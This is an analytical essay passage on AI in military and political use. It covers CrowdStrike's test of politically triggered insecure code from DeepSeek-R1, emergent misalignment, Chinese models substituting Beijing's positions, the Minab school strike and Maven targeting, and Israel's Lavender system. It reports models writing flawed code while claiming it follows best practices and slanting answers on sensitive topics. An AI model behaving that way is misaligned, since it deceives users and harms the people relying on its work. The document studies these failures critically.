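
CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (November 2025) tested whether political tuning could affect a task unrelated to politics. Researchers gave DeepSeek-R1 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. The system prompt described the model as a helpful assistant that generates code. The researchers then added phrases about the customer, such as "for a financial institution" or "based in Tibet", none of which was relevant to the code.

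They tested 121 versions of the system prompt, including the plain one. They ran each version five times on each of the 50 tasks, producing 30,250 responses per model. Another language model graded the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A person scored 85 of the responses to check the grader, which identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

When the prompt contained no added phrases, R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases. When the prompt described an industrial control system based in Tibet, R1 wrote code with severe vulnerabilities in 27.2% of cases. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, though the rise of 8.2 percentage points is 43% of the original rate. Mentions of the Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code.

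In one example, R1 wrote a sound program for handling PayPal payment notices when the prompt gave no location. When the prompt said the program was for a financial institution in Tibet, R1 left secret values in the code, handled users' data insecurely and wrote code that wasn't valid in its programming language, then described the result as following PayPal's best practices. CrowdStrike also asked for a whole website for a Uyghur community group. R1 built working pages but never added a check on who was logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's panel. The researchers repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. A similar site for a football fan club also had flaws, but much less serious ones.

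R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always agreed. Before refusing, R1 often wrote a detailed plan for the program in its reasoning text, which the researchers could read. Since no outside filter was running, the refusals must have come from the model's parameters. CEIAS cites a similar finding by Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, who saw sensitive facts in DeepSeek's reasoning that were missing from its final answers.

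The refusals are strong evidence of political tuning, but the evidence from code quality is weaker. CrowdStrike collected 250 responses to each version of the prompt, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable programs, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. If the baseline also rests on 250 responses and all of them are independent, chance would produce a difference that large about 3% of the time. But CrowdStrike compared 120 altered prompts with the plain one, and about six of them would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. The phrases CrowdStrike names are all ones that Beijing considers sensitive, which makes chance a less likely explanation. A full table of rates would show how strong the pattern is, but the post gives an exact rate for only one altered prompt.

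Grading errors would probably blur the difference rather than create it, unless words such as "Uyghur" in the code affected the grader. The post also has no figures for how the same phrases changed the Western models' code, so it's hard to rule out that odd political details in a prompt make many models write worse code.

CrowdStrike sells security products, and alarming research on AI-written code is good advertising for them. Its competitors' names were also among the phrases it tested. Both are reasons for someone else to repeat the experiment, which is feasible because R1 is open-weight and CrowdStrike's post describes the prompts. CEIAS repeats CrowdStrike's figures but did not rerun the test. CrowdStrike saw similar and often stronger effects in a smaller model trained on R1's answers, but the same team ran that test with the same method.

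CrowdStrike wrote that it lacked the information to establish the cause, but thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggested that training R1 to follow the Party line may have taught it to associate certain names with something bad, and that this association then affected the code it wrote.

### Side effects of narrow tuning

CrowdStrike calls this emergent misalignment, in which tuning a model on one narrow task changes its behaviour on unrelated ones. It cites *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which Betley and colleagues tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. The effect largely disappeared when the training examples contained the same insecure code but the user had asked for it for a security class. This suggests that the models learned something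 about the purpose of the code as well as how to write it.

That experiment changed the tuning and measured the result, so it shows that the effects of narrow tuning can spread. But it showed that training on bad code can lead to bad answers. It didn't test whether political training can lead to bad code, as CrowdStrike's explanation requires. R1's results could also have other causes. For example, the code in its training data that mentions Tibet may have been worse.

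One phrase on CrowdStrike's list, "run by the Islamic State", could help distinguish between these explanations, because almost any model would associate that group with harm. If R1's code also got worse with this phrase, the cause could be a general reaction to disapproved groups, and the Party line would only determine which groups those are. CrowdStrike's post doesn't give the rate for this phrase.

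Another way is to remove the political tuning and repeat the test. *Six misconceptions about large language models* describes independent groups that tuned R1 on factual answers to suppressed questions. The resulting versions refused less often and could still reason well. If one of them wrote equally secure code whether the prompt mentioned Tibet or no place at all, the political tuning would be the likely cause of the original gap. If the gap remained, something else would probably be the cause.

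CEIAS found a different side effect in answers to political questions about other countries. In April 2026 its researcher asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 36 countries and Taiwan. When asked how Australia viewed the international order, Kimi K2.5 began with Australia and moved on to the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party. Such shifts depended on the topic, not on the country's relations with Beijing. The models answered questions about food, geography and most economic subjects normally, but often used official Chinese phrases when asked about human rights, political opposition and sovereignty disputes. The table shows how often Chinese positions substantially displaced the answer on the ten most sensitive topics, excluding questions about Taiwan itself.

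| Model | Asked in English | Asked in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |

Each model answered each question once in each language, and Claude, an American model, did the scoring. The questions also went through OpenRouter, which passes them to various hosts that may add their own prompts or run altered versions of the models. The figures therefore describe what a typical OpenRouter user would see, and a downloaded copy might behave differently. But the differences are large, and Qwen's steady score shows that a company can operate under the same Chinese rules without so much spillover.

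Some evidence also suggests that censorship doesn't always pass from one model to another. CTGT, a San Francisco company, trained a new model on the answers of DeepSeek V4 Flash and compared the two on 152 pairs of prompts, as Albergotti (2026) reported in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*. DeepSeek's model answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the new model answered that the evidence showed they existed. CTGT sells models made this way, though not from Chinese ones, and it tested only one original model and one new one. Its result differs from CrowdStrike's finding that the smaller version of R1 was often more biased than the original. The choice of training examples may matter, since CTGT built its model for financial reasoning.

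### What carries over to a military model

The CEIAS results have the most direct military implication. When asked in Mandarin about each country's policy on Taiwan, the four models gave China's position instead of the country's own in 95% of answers. A Chinese planner who asked such a model how Japan would respond to a blockade of Taiwan could get Beijing's view of how Japan should respond. Like false readiness reports, this error would favor the official view, but it could occur without any officer lying.

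An average test score could hide political steering. A model used for staff work that answered 900 routine questions correctly but gave the official line on 75 of 100 sensitive ones would still score 92.5%. CAISI found DeepSeek's V4 Pro about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, which is evidence against widespread damage from political tuning, but ordinary benchmarks rarely contain the words that trigger the censorship.

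Several things weaken the inference from these chatbots to military systems. None of the experiments used a military model or a task such as estimating an enemy's losses. China's content rules are aimed at services for the public, and a PLA unit running a DeepSeek model on its own network, as some procurement requests envisage, could fine-tune the model to remove its political limits, though it would need permission, which an engineer might not want to request. CEIAS also asked its questions without giving the models any documents to consult. A planner could supply recent Japanese government documents, which might keep the model's answers closer to Japan's real position.

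The case for worrying about insecure military code is even weaker. CrowdStrike tested a model from January 2025 that DeepSeek has since replaced. A PLA programmer would probably mention Taiwan more often than Tibet or Falun Gong. CrowdStrike tested the phrase "based in Taiwan", but its post does not list it among the phrases that made the code worse. An army could easily check its own model by requesting the same program for a base in Taiwan, a base in an invented country and no stated location, then comparing the flaws.

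Grok is a closer parallel for the United States than DeepSeek, because an official or a vendor could slant an American model through its prompt without any content law. The incidents of 2025 show that such an edit can affect answers on unrelated subjects and that a harmless-looking line about tone can do serious damage. A similar edit to a classified model could take longer to notice. Grok posted its answers in public, where thousands of people could see that a reply about baseball had turned into one about South Africa. If an instruction made a classified model slightly more optimistic about one weapon, far fewer people would read its answers, and those answers would seem plausible.

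## The Minab school strike and US target records

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, a missile hit a girls' primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. It killed more than 150 people, most of them children. US target data apparently still listed the building as part of a naval base, although its use had changed. An outdated record can cause this kind of error even when there is no political pressure on a model and no officer has lied.

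### The strike

US officials said American and Israeli strikes across Iran began at 9:45 that morning. The provincial governor said the school was hit an hour later, according to Amnesty International (2026). Air Force Times identifies the weapon as a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, reports that at least two alleged US missiles struck the school and a pharmacy beside it.

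Sources disagree on the death toll. Airwars counts at least 157 dead and 95 wounded. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) gives the same total, including 120 schoolchildren and at least 26 staff. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. Air Force Times gives 168 as the total death toll, so someone may have confused the number of children with the total. In a letter, a group of Democratic senators cited a total of at least 175 and wrote that, if true, this would be the US military's largest civilian casualty incident since 1991 (U.S. Senate, 2026).

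The school lay inside the same walled compound as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and its building had once belonged to that base, according to the Associated Press (2026). It was one of more than 30 schools of the same name for children whose families had close ties to the Guard or other state institutions. Satellite images show roughly when the building was separated from the base. The New York Times (2026) found that a fence went up between 2013 and 2016 and that the watchtowers near the building disappeared. The Washington Post (2026) found that new, separate entrances were added between mid-2015 and early 2016, and that a play area was visible in Google Earth images from as early as 2017. The school also had its own website.

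NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026) concluded from commercial images that the school was hit during a precision strike on the neighbouring military complex, possibly because of outdated targeting information. The weapons probably hit the buildings they were aimed at, but the school should not have been on the target list.

### What the inquiry has found

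Reuters reported on 5 March that an initial military investigation had found US forces likely responsible for the strike (recalled in Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Six days later, the New York Times reported that officers had created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service. People briefed on the inquiry still did not know why the officers had used old data or who had failed to verify it.

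*US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, by CNN's Cohen, gives the fullest account of what happened next. The military normally assesses a notable strike in three stages. Analysts finished the first two within a week, and the results pointed to the United States. The third stage, in which the DIA usually reviews all the relevant imagery and intelligence, had not begun by early July because nobody had ordered it. A general from outside US Central Command (CENTCOM) ran a separate investigation and submitted a report in April, which CENTCOM kept.

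A US official told CNN that the separate investigation replaced the third stage, and that the delay arose because the failures went back years and needed more study. CNN's other sources said CENTCOM had "locked down" the interviews with those involved. The official's explanation could account for a late report, but it doesn't explain why commanders who were still attacking Iran could not learn from the interviews.

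Senators have tried to force the report's release, in one case by seeking to block Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel funds. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported in October that the Pentagon would hold the report until after the midterm elections. The elections were in November, and the report has still not appeared.

The US government has not formally accepted responsibility. CENTCOM commander Admiral Brad Cooper testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. He also said in May that the school was on an "active IRGC [Revolutionary Guard] cruise missile base", according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran school allegedly hit by US was on active missile site* (2026). Even if he is right, the US target record could still have been wrong about the school, since a working base can have a school inside its outer wall.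 President Trump said in July that old intelligence or a mistake was possible, but doubted that any report could be conclusive. He also suggested, without evidence, that images of American missile fragments at the site might be AI-generated.

Iran blames American airstrikes for the deaths of children at the Minab school. In November, its government urged the world to remember them, according to Middle East Monitor's *Iran urges world to remember scores of children killed in US airstrikes* (2026). Eight UN experts had called for an independent investigation in March. This would help because both governments have an interest in the result.

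### How a building becomes a target

An entry in a target database begins when an analyst decides what a building is. The DIA oversees the Modernized Integrated Database, which holds these entries, and its delayed replacement, MARS. Each entry records a site's location and purpose. When a command plans a campaign, its officers choose entries that suit their aims and work out exact coordinates for the weapons. Intelligence staff are supposed to vet each target by checking that the information about it is correct. Commanders and lawyers then validate it by deciding whether an attack would be lawful and useful.

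Reviewers normally recheck targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. If something looks odd, they can request a pixel-by-pixel software comparison of satellite images. It is unclear whether anyone requested one for Minab. Semafor notes that reviewers who had only the old information, and did not compare old images with new ones, would have had little reason to doubt the target.

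According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, the DIA's code still marked the school as part of the military installation, and CENTCOM officers reportedly turned that code into coordinates without checking it against current imagery.

An old entry can pass many reviews if every reviewer checks the target package against the same database it came from. The readiness model passed its test for a similar reason, since its test labels came from the same officers as its training labels. In a second U.S. Senate (2026) letter, Senator Tim Kaine wrote that an analyst had raised concerns about the building as early as 2019, but that the military kept revalidating it as a target.

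The Decoder, summarising reporting by the Los Angeles Times, says the analyst's warning was stored in a tool with no link to the target database. If so, an officer who opened the database entry would have seen no sign that a colleague doubted it.

Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform also contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Two of the sources said this contributed directly to the strike on the school. If they are right, the military had a working way to detect old entries and let its commanders ignore it.

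### Maven and Claude in the Iran campaign

In the Iran campaign, Maven's map showed Iranian positions drawn from radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, intercepted communications and other sources. Maven also suggested weapons, picked out the American unit best placed to attack a target and proposed a direction of attack. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* takes this description from a talk that the Pentagon's AI chief gave at a Palantir conference. The description is a good guide to Maven's functions but not to how well they worked.

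Kane and Chaudhry (2026), citing Washington Post reporting, write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that CENTCOM used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. That is an average of one target every 86 seconds, more than double the pace at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic at about the same time drew extra attention to Claude's role.

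The word "generate" could mean that a program found a missile launcher in new drone footage and proposed it as a target, or that it retrieved a building that had been in the database for years and added it to a list. Launchers move, so finding one takes recent sensor data. A naval base does not move, and a program that retrieved one would copy whatever descriptions of its buildings were in the database.

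Cooper said AI tools had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, but that humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot", DefenseScoop reported. Cooper did not name the tools. US officials have confirmed that AI processed intelligence and helped analysts identify potential targets in the campaign, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026).

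None of these accounts shows that a particular model was used at a particular step in choosing the school. They don't establish whether Claude read the DIA's entry, whether Maven ranked the building or whether an image recogniser analysed a recent picture of it. Semafor's unnamed sources blamed people rather than AI. Even proof that the target had passed through Maven would not show that a model helped choose it, because officers also use Maven as an ordinary map and planning tool.

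### A stale record, a bad ranking or too little time

The strongest evidence is for an outdated target record. Public satellite images show that the building had been separate from the base for about a decade. Several news organisations have sources who say that the target data did not reflect this, but that claim depends on unnamed officials and a report that nobody outside the government has been able to read.

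Lawfare, a legal publication, argues that the main problem isn't whether AI was part of the process. This is fair regarding the record, since the DIA's entry was wrong before any model could have read it, and staff using paper files could have made the same mistake. But AI's involvement would still affect the remedy. If a language model had summarised the entry and left out its age or the alert attached to it, for example, the summary would need fixing as well as the database. No one has reported that this happened.

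A model may also have ranked the bad record highly. The Guard's navy was a top target of the American campaign, so a program that sorted targets by military value would probably have put the navy's buildings near the top, as would an officer with the same list. To find out whether the school would have stayed on the list without the system's recommendation, investigators would need Maven's logs, which should show what the system recommended and what officers changed. Until someone publishes those logs, this explanation is only a guess.

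The claim about the pace of targeting is better supported, although "no time for checks" overstates it. CNN's sources describe a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. However, the missile hit the school only about an hour into the campaign, so officers had probably approved the target before the first strike. The building could not move and Washington had a large say in when the war began, so officers could probably have taken more time to check the target.

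If an analyst needed half an hour to compare old and new images of one site, checking 1,000 targets would take roughly 500 hours, which 63 analysts could finish in an eight-hour shift. The half hour is an assumption, and difficult sites would take longer, but a command that is preparing a war can spread this work over weeks. The commanders seem to have had the option of checking the old entries or striking fewer targets, but they accepted the risk.

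AI may have made that choice harder even if no model handled the school. Software that finds targets in seconds doesn't shorten the time a person needs to verify them, so unverified targets accumulate unless the command adds reviewers. This is an inference from Cooper's remarks about speed, and it would apply to any fast source of targets.

The evidence suggests that the error began with an outdated record and that haste was one reason nobody caught it in time. It doesn't show that a model's ranking contributed.

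### Cuts to civilian-harm staff

The Pentagon's Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response plan, launched in 2022, might have supplied the missing check. It called for real-time mapping of where civilians were and closer analysis of risks before an attack. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. According to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), the most senior commanders had advised Hegseth to keep it when he asked them about cutting it. Air Force Times reports that staff were cut by about 90% and that CENTCOM's team went from ten people to one.

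Current and former officials told Allam that the programme's policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the past year. This is plausible for Minab, because someone assigned to map civilians around a Guard base would have looked for the evidence that the target record lacked, and the school's website was easy to find.

Yet the false entry was already in the records in 2022 and remained there throughout the three years in which the programme's staff were in place. The building was no longer part of the base by 2016, and an analyst had questioned the entry by 2019. The staff may never have looked at Minab, since Iran was not then a theatre of war. The cuts removed people who might have caught the mistake before the strike, but nobody has shown that they would have reviewed this target. Defense One reported in August that the Pentagon might restore part of the programme.

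### Why better training would not have corrected the record

The fault at Minab was an outdated DIA entry in the operational data, which retraining a model would not have corrected. Because the entry listed the building as part of a naval base, even a model that made no mistakes would have treated it as important.

An image-recognition model that could tell a school from a barracks might have helped. Just Security notes that by 2026 the site had three public entrances and a sports field painted on the asphalt. But someone would have had to run the model on a recent image of the site, and an analyst with the same image could have noticed the same features.

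Each entry in the database should show both when someone last edited or approved it and the date of the newest image or report behind it. Otherwise, old information looks recent each time someone revalidates it. If an officer approves a target in 2025 from a picture taken in 2012, the entry should still give 2012 as the date of the evidence.

A recheck at Minab could have used an image from as far back as 2017, which would have shown the play area. Other sites can change within weeks, and some changes aren't visible from above, such as when displaced families move into an empty barracks. Public information can fill part of this gap. The Decoder describes a proposal for software that would automatically compare targets with services such as Google Maps and send any conflict to a person. An enemy could mark its bases as schools online, which is a good reason for the software to flag such sites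 instead of removing them as targets.

A mandatory recheck would make the warnings effective. If the newest evidence was older than a set limit, the target platform could withhold coordinates until someone attached a recent image and recorded what it showed. Commanders would sometimes need an exception for an urgent target, but the system could require a name and a written reason. An exception would be hard to justify for a fixed building chosen before a war. The recheck would still fail if reviewers rushed through it and approved whatever they saw.

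Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the laws of war require. Changes made after the strike suggest that more precautions were feasible. CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven, according to *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg reporting from September. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. CENTCOM also uses more public information and has tightened its reviews before strikes.

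The summary gives no figures on how many outdated entries the new checks catch. Maven also cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. If Maven flags a school but nobody changes the DIA's entry, officers who use another system will still see a naval base, much as they did after the analyst's warning in 2019.

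## Israel's Lavender system and doubtful labels

A photograph cannot show whether a man belongs to an armed group, so that label is harder to check than the outdated record behind the Minab strike, which a recent photograph could have corrected. Intelligence officers who served in Israel's war in Gaza say the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) estimated membership with a system called Lavender, which compared people's phone use, contacts and movements with those of known militants. They also say commanders wanted more targets than the system could reliably supply. The IDF denies most of this account.

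### What the officers described

The journalist Yuval Abraham made Lavender public in April 2024 with his +972 Magazine investigation *‘Lavender’*. He interviewed six anonymous officers who had worked with AI targeting tools in the war that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023.

They said Lavender used surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be active in the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group. People who scored above a threshold became potential targets. At its peak the list had 37,000 names, about 1.6% of the population, and most were suspected junior militants. Another program, called Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a listed person came home.

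In earlier wars, the army bombed homes only to kill senior commanders, and officers built a case against each one by hand. After 7 October, it made every member of Hamas's military wing a target, far too many to investigate by hand. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's selections and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the lists without looking at the underlying intelligence. A senior officer whom +972 calls B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, only to make sure that the target was a man.

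The witnesses disagree about some of the timing. One said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. If so, it ended around the time the others say the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists. Another said that the home-tracking programs didn't include everyone on the list until some weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza. The figure of 37,000 counts people marked, not people attacked, and nobody has established how many died because of a Lavender score.

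### The military's denial

In a statement printed in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the IDF said it had no AI system that identifies militants or "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it may attack. It said its directives require an analyst to examine every target independently. In a separate account, the IDF (2024) presents its data tools as the kind of big-data processing that militaries use worldwide.

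Some of this is compatible with what the officers said. A directive can require a check that officers in a hurry skip, and officers can treat a database as a target list even if nobody formally approved it as one. In *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), the war crimes researcher Christopher Elliott also found the two accounts partly compatible and asked what vetting follows the machine's initial screening.

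The IDF's denial that it predicts who is a militant is harder to reconcile with the evidence. In 2023 "Colonel Yoav", the head of the AI centre in Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, gave a lecture at Tel Aviv University, and +972 obtained the footage and slides. Yoav described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, and said that the unit had used it in May 2021. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," Yoav explained, adding that people make the final decisions. The system in the lecture may not have been Lavender, but as described it was the kind of tool that the IDF later said it did not use.

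### What later reporting adds

Several outlets repeated the claims in 2024 but could not test them. Fortune (2024) noted that the sources were unnamed and that it could not verify their accounts. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, concluded that nobody could fully judge the reports without access to the IDF's systems, though the evidence suggested that the army had used AI more for speed than for accuracy. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four Israeli digital tools relied on faulty data and rough approximations.

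According to The Jerusalem Post, the Washington Post reported that senior IDF officers had debated the quality of intelligence gathered by AI and whether the AI's recommendations had received enough scrutiny.

The 10% error rate attributed to Lavender looks better established than it is because many publications mention it. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a paper on AI and authoritarian government, lists it as a feature of the system, but it is the same figure Abraham's sources gave. Wood and colleagues acknowledge that information on Lavender comes mainly from reporters' interviews with Israeli analysts.

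In September 2026 Abraham and Rachel Szor released a documentary, *NAZA*, named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. They write in *‘NAZA’* (Abraham and Szor, 2026) that they interviewed 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. Abraham had already published some of the testimony in earlier articles, so the 24 may include some of the original six, and the film is not a fully independent confirmation.

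The IDF replied that nobody could verify who the witnesses were or even whether they had served. In October it published a longer rebuttal, which Ben Kimon (2026) reported in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*. The IDF repeated that Lavender only assists analysts, and argued that the interviewees usually described just the early intelligence stages and had to guess how commanders approved strikes. That is a fair criticism of what they say about approvals, but it does little to weaken their account of Lavender, which is a tool for the early stages.

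The Guardian, which produced the film, responded that its investigation was based on classified documents and more than 100 sources, according to the Israeli newspaper Maariv. A document recording Lavender's thresholds or test results would be stronger evidence than any interview.

The IDF discusses Lavender by name, so its existence is no longer in dispute. The claims about the 37,000 names, the 90% result and the 20-second reviews still rest on testimony.

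### How a model learns resemblance

Developers need examples of militants to train a model that finds them. Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist who published a paper on Lavender with the legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock in June 2026, says in the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026) that Lavender's developers used positive-unlabelled learning. They had a few confirmed members, the "positive" cases, and many people whose status was uncertain. The model scores each person by how closely their data resembles that of the confirmed members. Rehak's description draws on journalists' reports, but it fits the slides from Colonel Yoav's lecture.

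The label here is a proxy. It records that the army has listed someone as a member, which isn't the same as membership. Let *y* = 1 if a person is a member, *s* = 1 if the army has listed them, and *x* be their phone, contact and movement data. If everyone on the army's list really is a member, then

P(*s* = 1 | *x*) = P(*s* = 1 | *y* = 1, *x*) × P(*y* = 1 | *x*).

The model can learn the left side, the chance that someone with this data is on the list. The army wants the last term, the chance that such a person is a member. Both rank people in the same order if the middle term is constant, meaning the army was equally likely to have listed any member, whatever their data looked like.

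In Gaza, the known members probably differed from the people Lavender was looking for. B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war, so the known members were presumably more senior or more closely watched. Lavender could give a low score to a junior fighter who never phones a commander and a high score to the commander's brother, who phones every day. The officers said that Lavender had mistakenly flagged relatives of militants.

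A book by the commander of Unit 8200 doesn't mention Lavender, but it gives examples of data that could raise a person's score in such a system. These include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address often. They may be useful clues in peacetime, but in a war civilians flee their homes and lose or swap their phones, so the same clues point to far more people who have nothing to do with Hamas.

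One source, who had worked with the data science team that trained Lavender, said the labels were wrong because the team had applied the term "Hamas operative" loosely. It included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, among them civil-defence workers. A model trained on their communications would learn to flag similar people. Only this source made the claim about the training data, but others listed police and civil-defence workers among Lavender's typical errors, which is consistent with such labels.

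False readiness reports would mislead a Chinese model in much the same way, though in the Israeli case the developers' choice of a broad definition was enough, without anyone lying.

The 90% result may have the same weakness. A random sample of 300 would put the true figure within about 3.4 percentage points, so chance is not the main problem. But the staff reportedly checked for affiliation with Hamas, and a civil-defence worker is arguably affiliated with the government that Hamas runs. If the checkers counted such people as correct, the share of actual fighters on the list was below 90%. +972 describes the other 10% as people outside the military wing, which is right only if the checkers counted only members of that wing as correct.

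Some errors came from faulty operational data, like the stale record at Minab, rather than from the model. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened because a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or someone else, and the army then bombed the new owner.

### An invented example with a million people

Suppose an army screens 1,000,000 people, of whom 20,000 belong to an armed group. Even a model that seems accurate, finding 90% of the members and wrongly flagging only 2% of the other 980,000 people, would flag 18,000 members and 19,600 non-members. Fewer than half of the 37,600 people flagged would be members.

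Because members are rare, even a small error rate among the 980,000 non-members produces more false alarms than the 18,000 members the model finds. The total number of people flagged is close to the 37,000 in the reports about Lavender, but this is a coincidence, and the example is not an estimate of Lavender's accuracy.

Commanders who want more names can lower the threshold. The rates in the other two rows of this table are also invented.

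| Threshold | Members found | Others flagged | Total flagged | Share who are members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (60% of members, 0.2% of others) | 12,000 | 1,960 | 13,960 | 86% |
| Middle (90% of members, 2% of others) | 18,000 | 19,600 | 37,600 | 48% |
| Low (95% of members, 5% of others) | 19,000 | 49,000 | 68,000 | 28% |

Lowering the threshold from middle to low adds 30,400 names, of which only 1,000, about 3%, are members. Most people who closely resemble known members are already on the list, so the lower threshold mainly adds people who resemble them only slightly.

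In this example, 90% is the share of all members that the model finds, whereas Abraham's sources meant the share of flagged people who turned out to be affiliated with Hamas, which corresponds to the last column. To reach 90% in that column while still finding 18,000 members, the invented model could wrongly flag only about 2,000 people, or 0.2% of non-members. A model could be that accurate, but a sample check applies only to the threshold in force when staff drew the sample, and none of the officers describes a second check at a lower threshold.

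### "Bring us more targets"

B. said that on days when too few people had a high enough score, "we attacked at a lower threshold". The officers were under constant pressure, B. said: "'Bring us more targets.' They really shouted at us."

This kind of pressure leaves the model unchanged. If the system flags everyone whose score is at least *τ*, then *τ* is a setting outside the model, and lowering it doesn't change the score of anyone in Gaza. An engineer who inspected the training data and parameters for tampering would find none. But a place on the list becomes weaker evidence against a person, and an officer who sees only the name can't know that it was added under a looser rule.

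B. said that the army also sometimes broadened its definition of a Hamas operative, and that the machine then began to flag police officers and civil-defence staff. B. didn't make clear whether the army did this by adjusting the threshold or by using new training labels, which would have changed the model itself.

Political leaders were also demanding more strikes. Ben Daniel's openly polemical essay *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026) cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war, at which the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, reported that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked, "Why not 5,000 targets?" Halevi said that the army didn't have that many approved, and Netanyahu answered that he didn't care about targets and wanted buildings brought down. The army said it had attacked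 15,000 targets by 10 November, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014.

Ben Daniel argues that AI closed the gap between what the government wanted and what the army's procedures could supply. The timing is consistent with this, but the total of 15,000 doesn't show how many came from Lavender, and Netanyahu was talking about buildings. Nobody has traced his demand to the people who set the threshold, so B.'s testimony is the more direct evidence, although it comes from one officer.

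The pressure does not have to come as an order. Another of Abraham's sources added about 1,200 people to the home-tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. In Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots*, a former senior US military official said that demand for targets grows in every conflict once forces have worked through the list they prepared beforehand.

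An army could make this visible by recording every threshold change and who ordered it, and by checking a new random sample of only the added names each time. In the example, 100 of the names added at the low threshold would include about three members, whereas 100 from the whole list would include about 28, making the change look much less harmful.

### What a 20-second review can catch

B. said that staff checked Lavender's work at first, but came to rely on it because it was right most of the time. Automation bias usually develops this way. But the officers also said that the army told them to treat Lavender's selections essentially as orders. Officers who accept a selection because they were told to are not showing automation bias, and training them to be sceptical won't help if they aren't allowed the time to check.

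Spending 20 seconds rather than half an hour on each of 37,000 reviews cuts the total time from 18,500 hours to about 206.

The check could catch some errors. Officers listened for a male voice, on the assumption that the armed groups' military wings have no women, so they could notice when a militant had given his phone to his wife. If half of the 19,600 people wrongly flagged in the example were women, the check would remove those 9,800 and raise the share of members among those flagged from 48% to about 65%. But it couldn't catch a phone that had gone to a son, a brother or any other civilian man. A model trained on male militants would probably flag mostly men anyway, so there would be fewer women for the check to remove.

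A mistake at this point could kill a whole household, because the army often attacked people at home. Two sources said that in the first weeks of the war it permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. The IDF denies that its directives ever automatically approved a fixed number of civilian deaths.

Research on automation bias makes the officers' description plausible, though none of it measured their behaviour. Verfassungsblog's *Gaza, Artificial Intelligence, and Kill Lists* (2024) reports warnings from human rights and humanitarian organisations about "routinization" among officers who work with such systems. Wood and colleagues add that the way software presents a recommendation can predispose people to accept it. According to Defense One, researchers at the Wharton business school found in January 2026 that people using language models spent less and less time checking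 answers and followed the AI even when they knew it was wrong. Lavender reportedly produced scores, not fluent text, so the effect may differ in size for its users.

The IDF could test how well reviewers catch misidentified civilians by adding records of known civilians to their queue and counting how many they reject. If reviewers with 20 seconds per record approve nearly all of the civilian men as targets, their approval adds almost no information beyond the score.

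### People also choose the wrong targets

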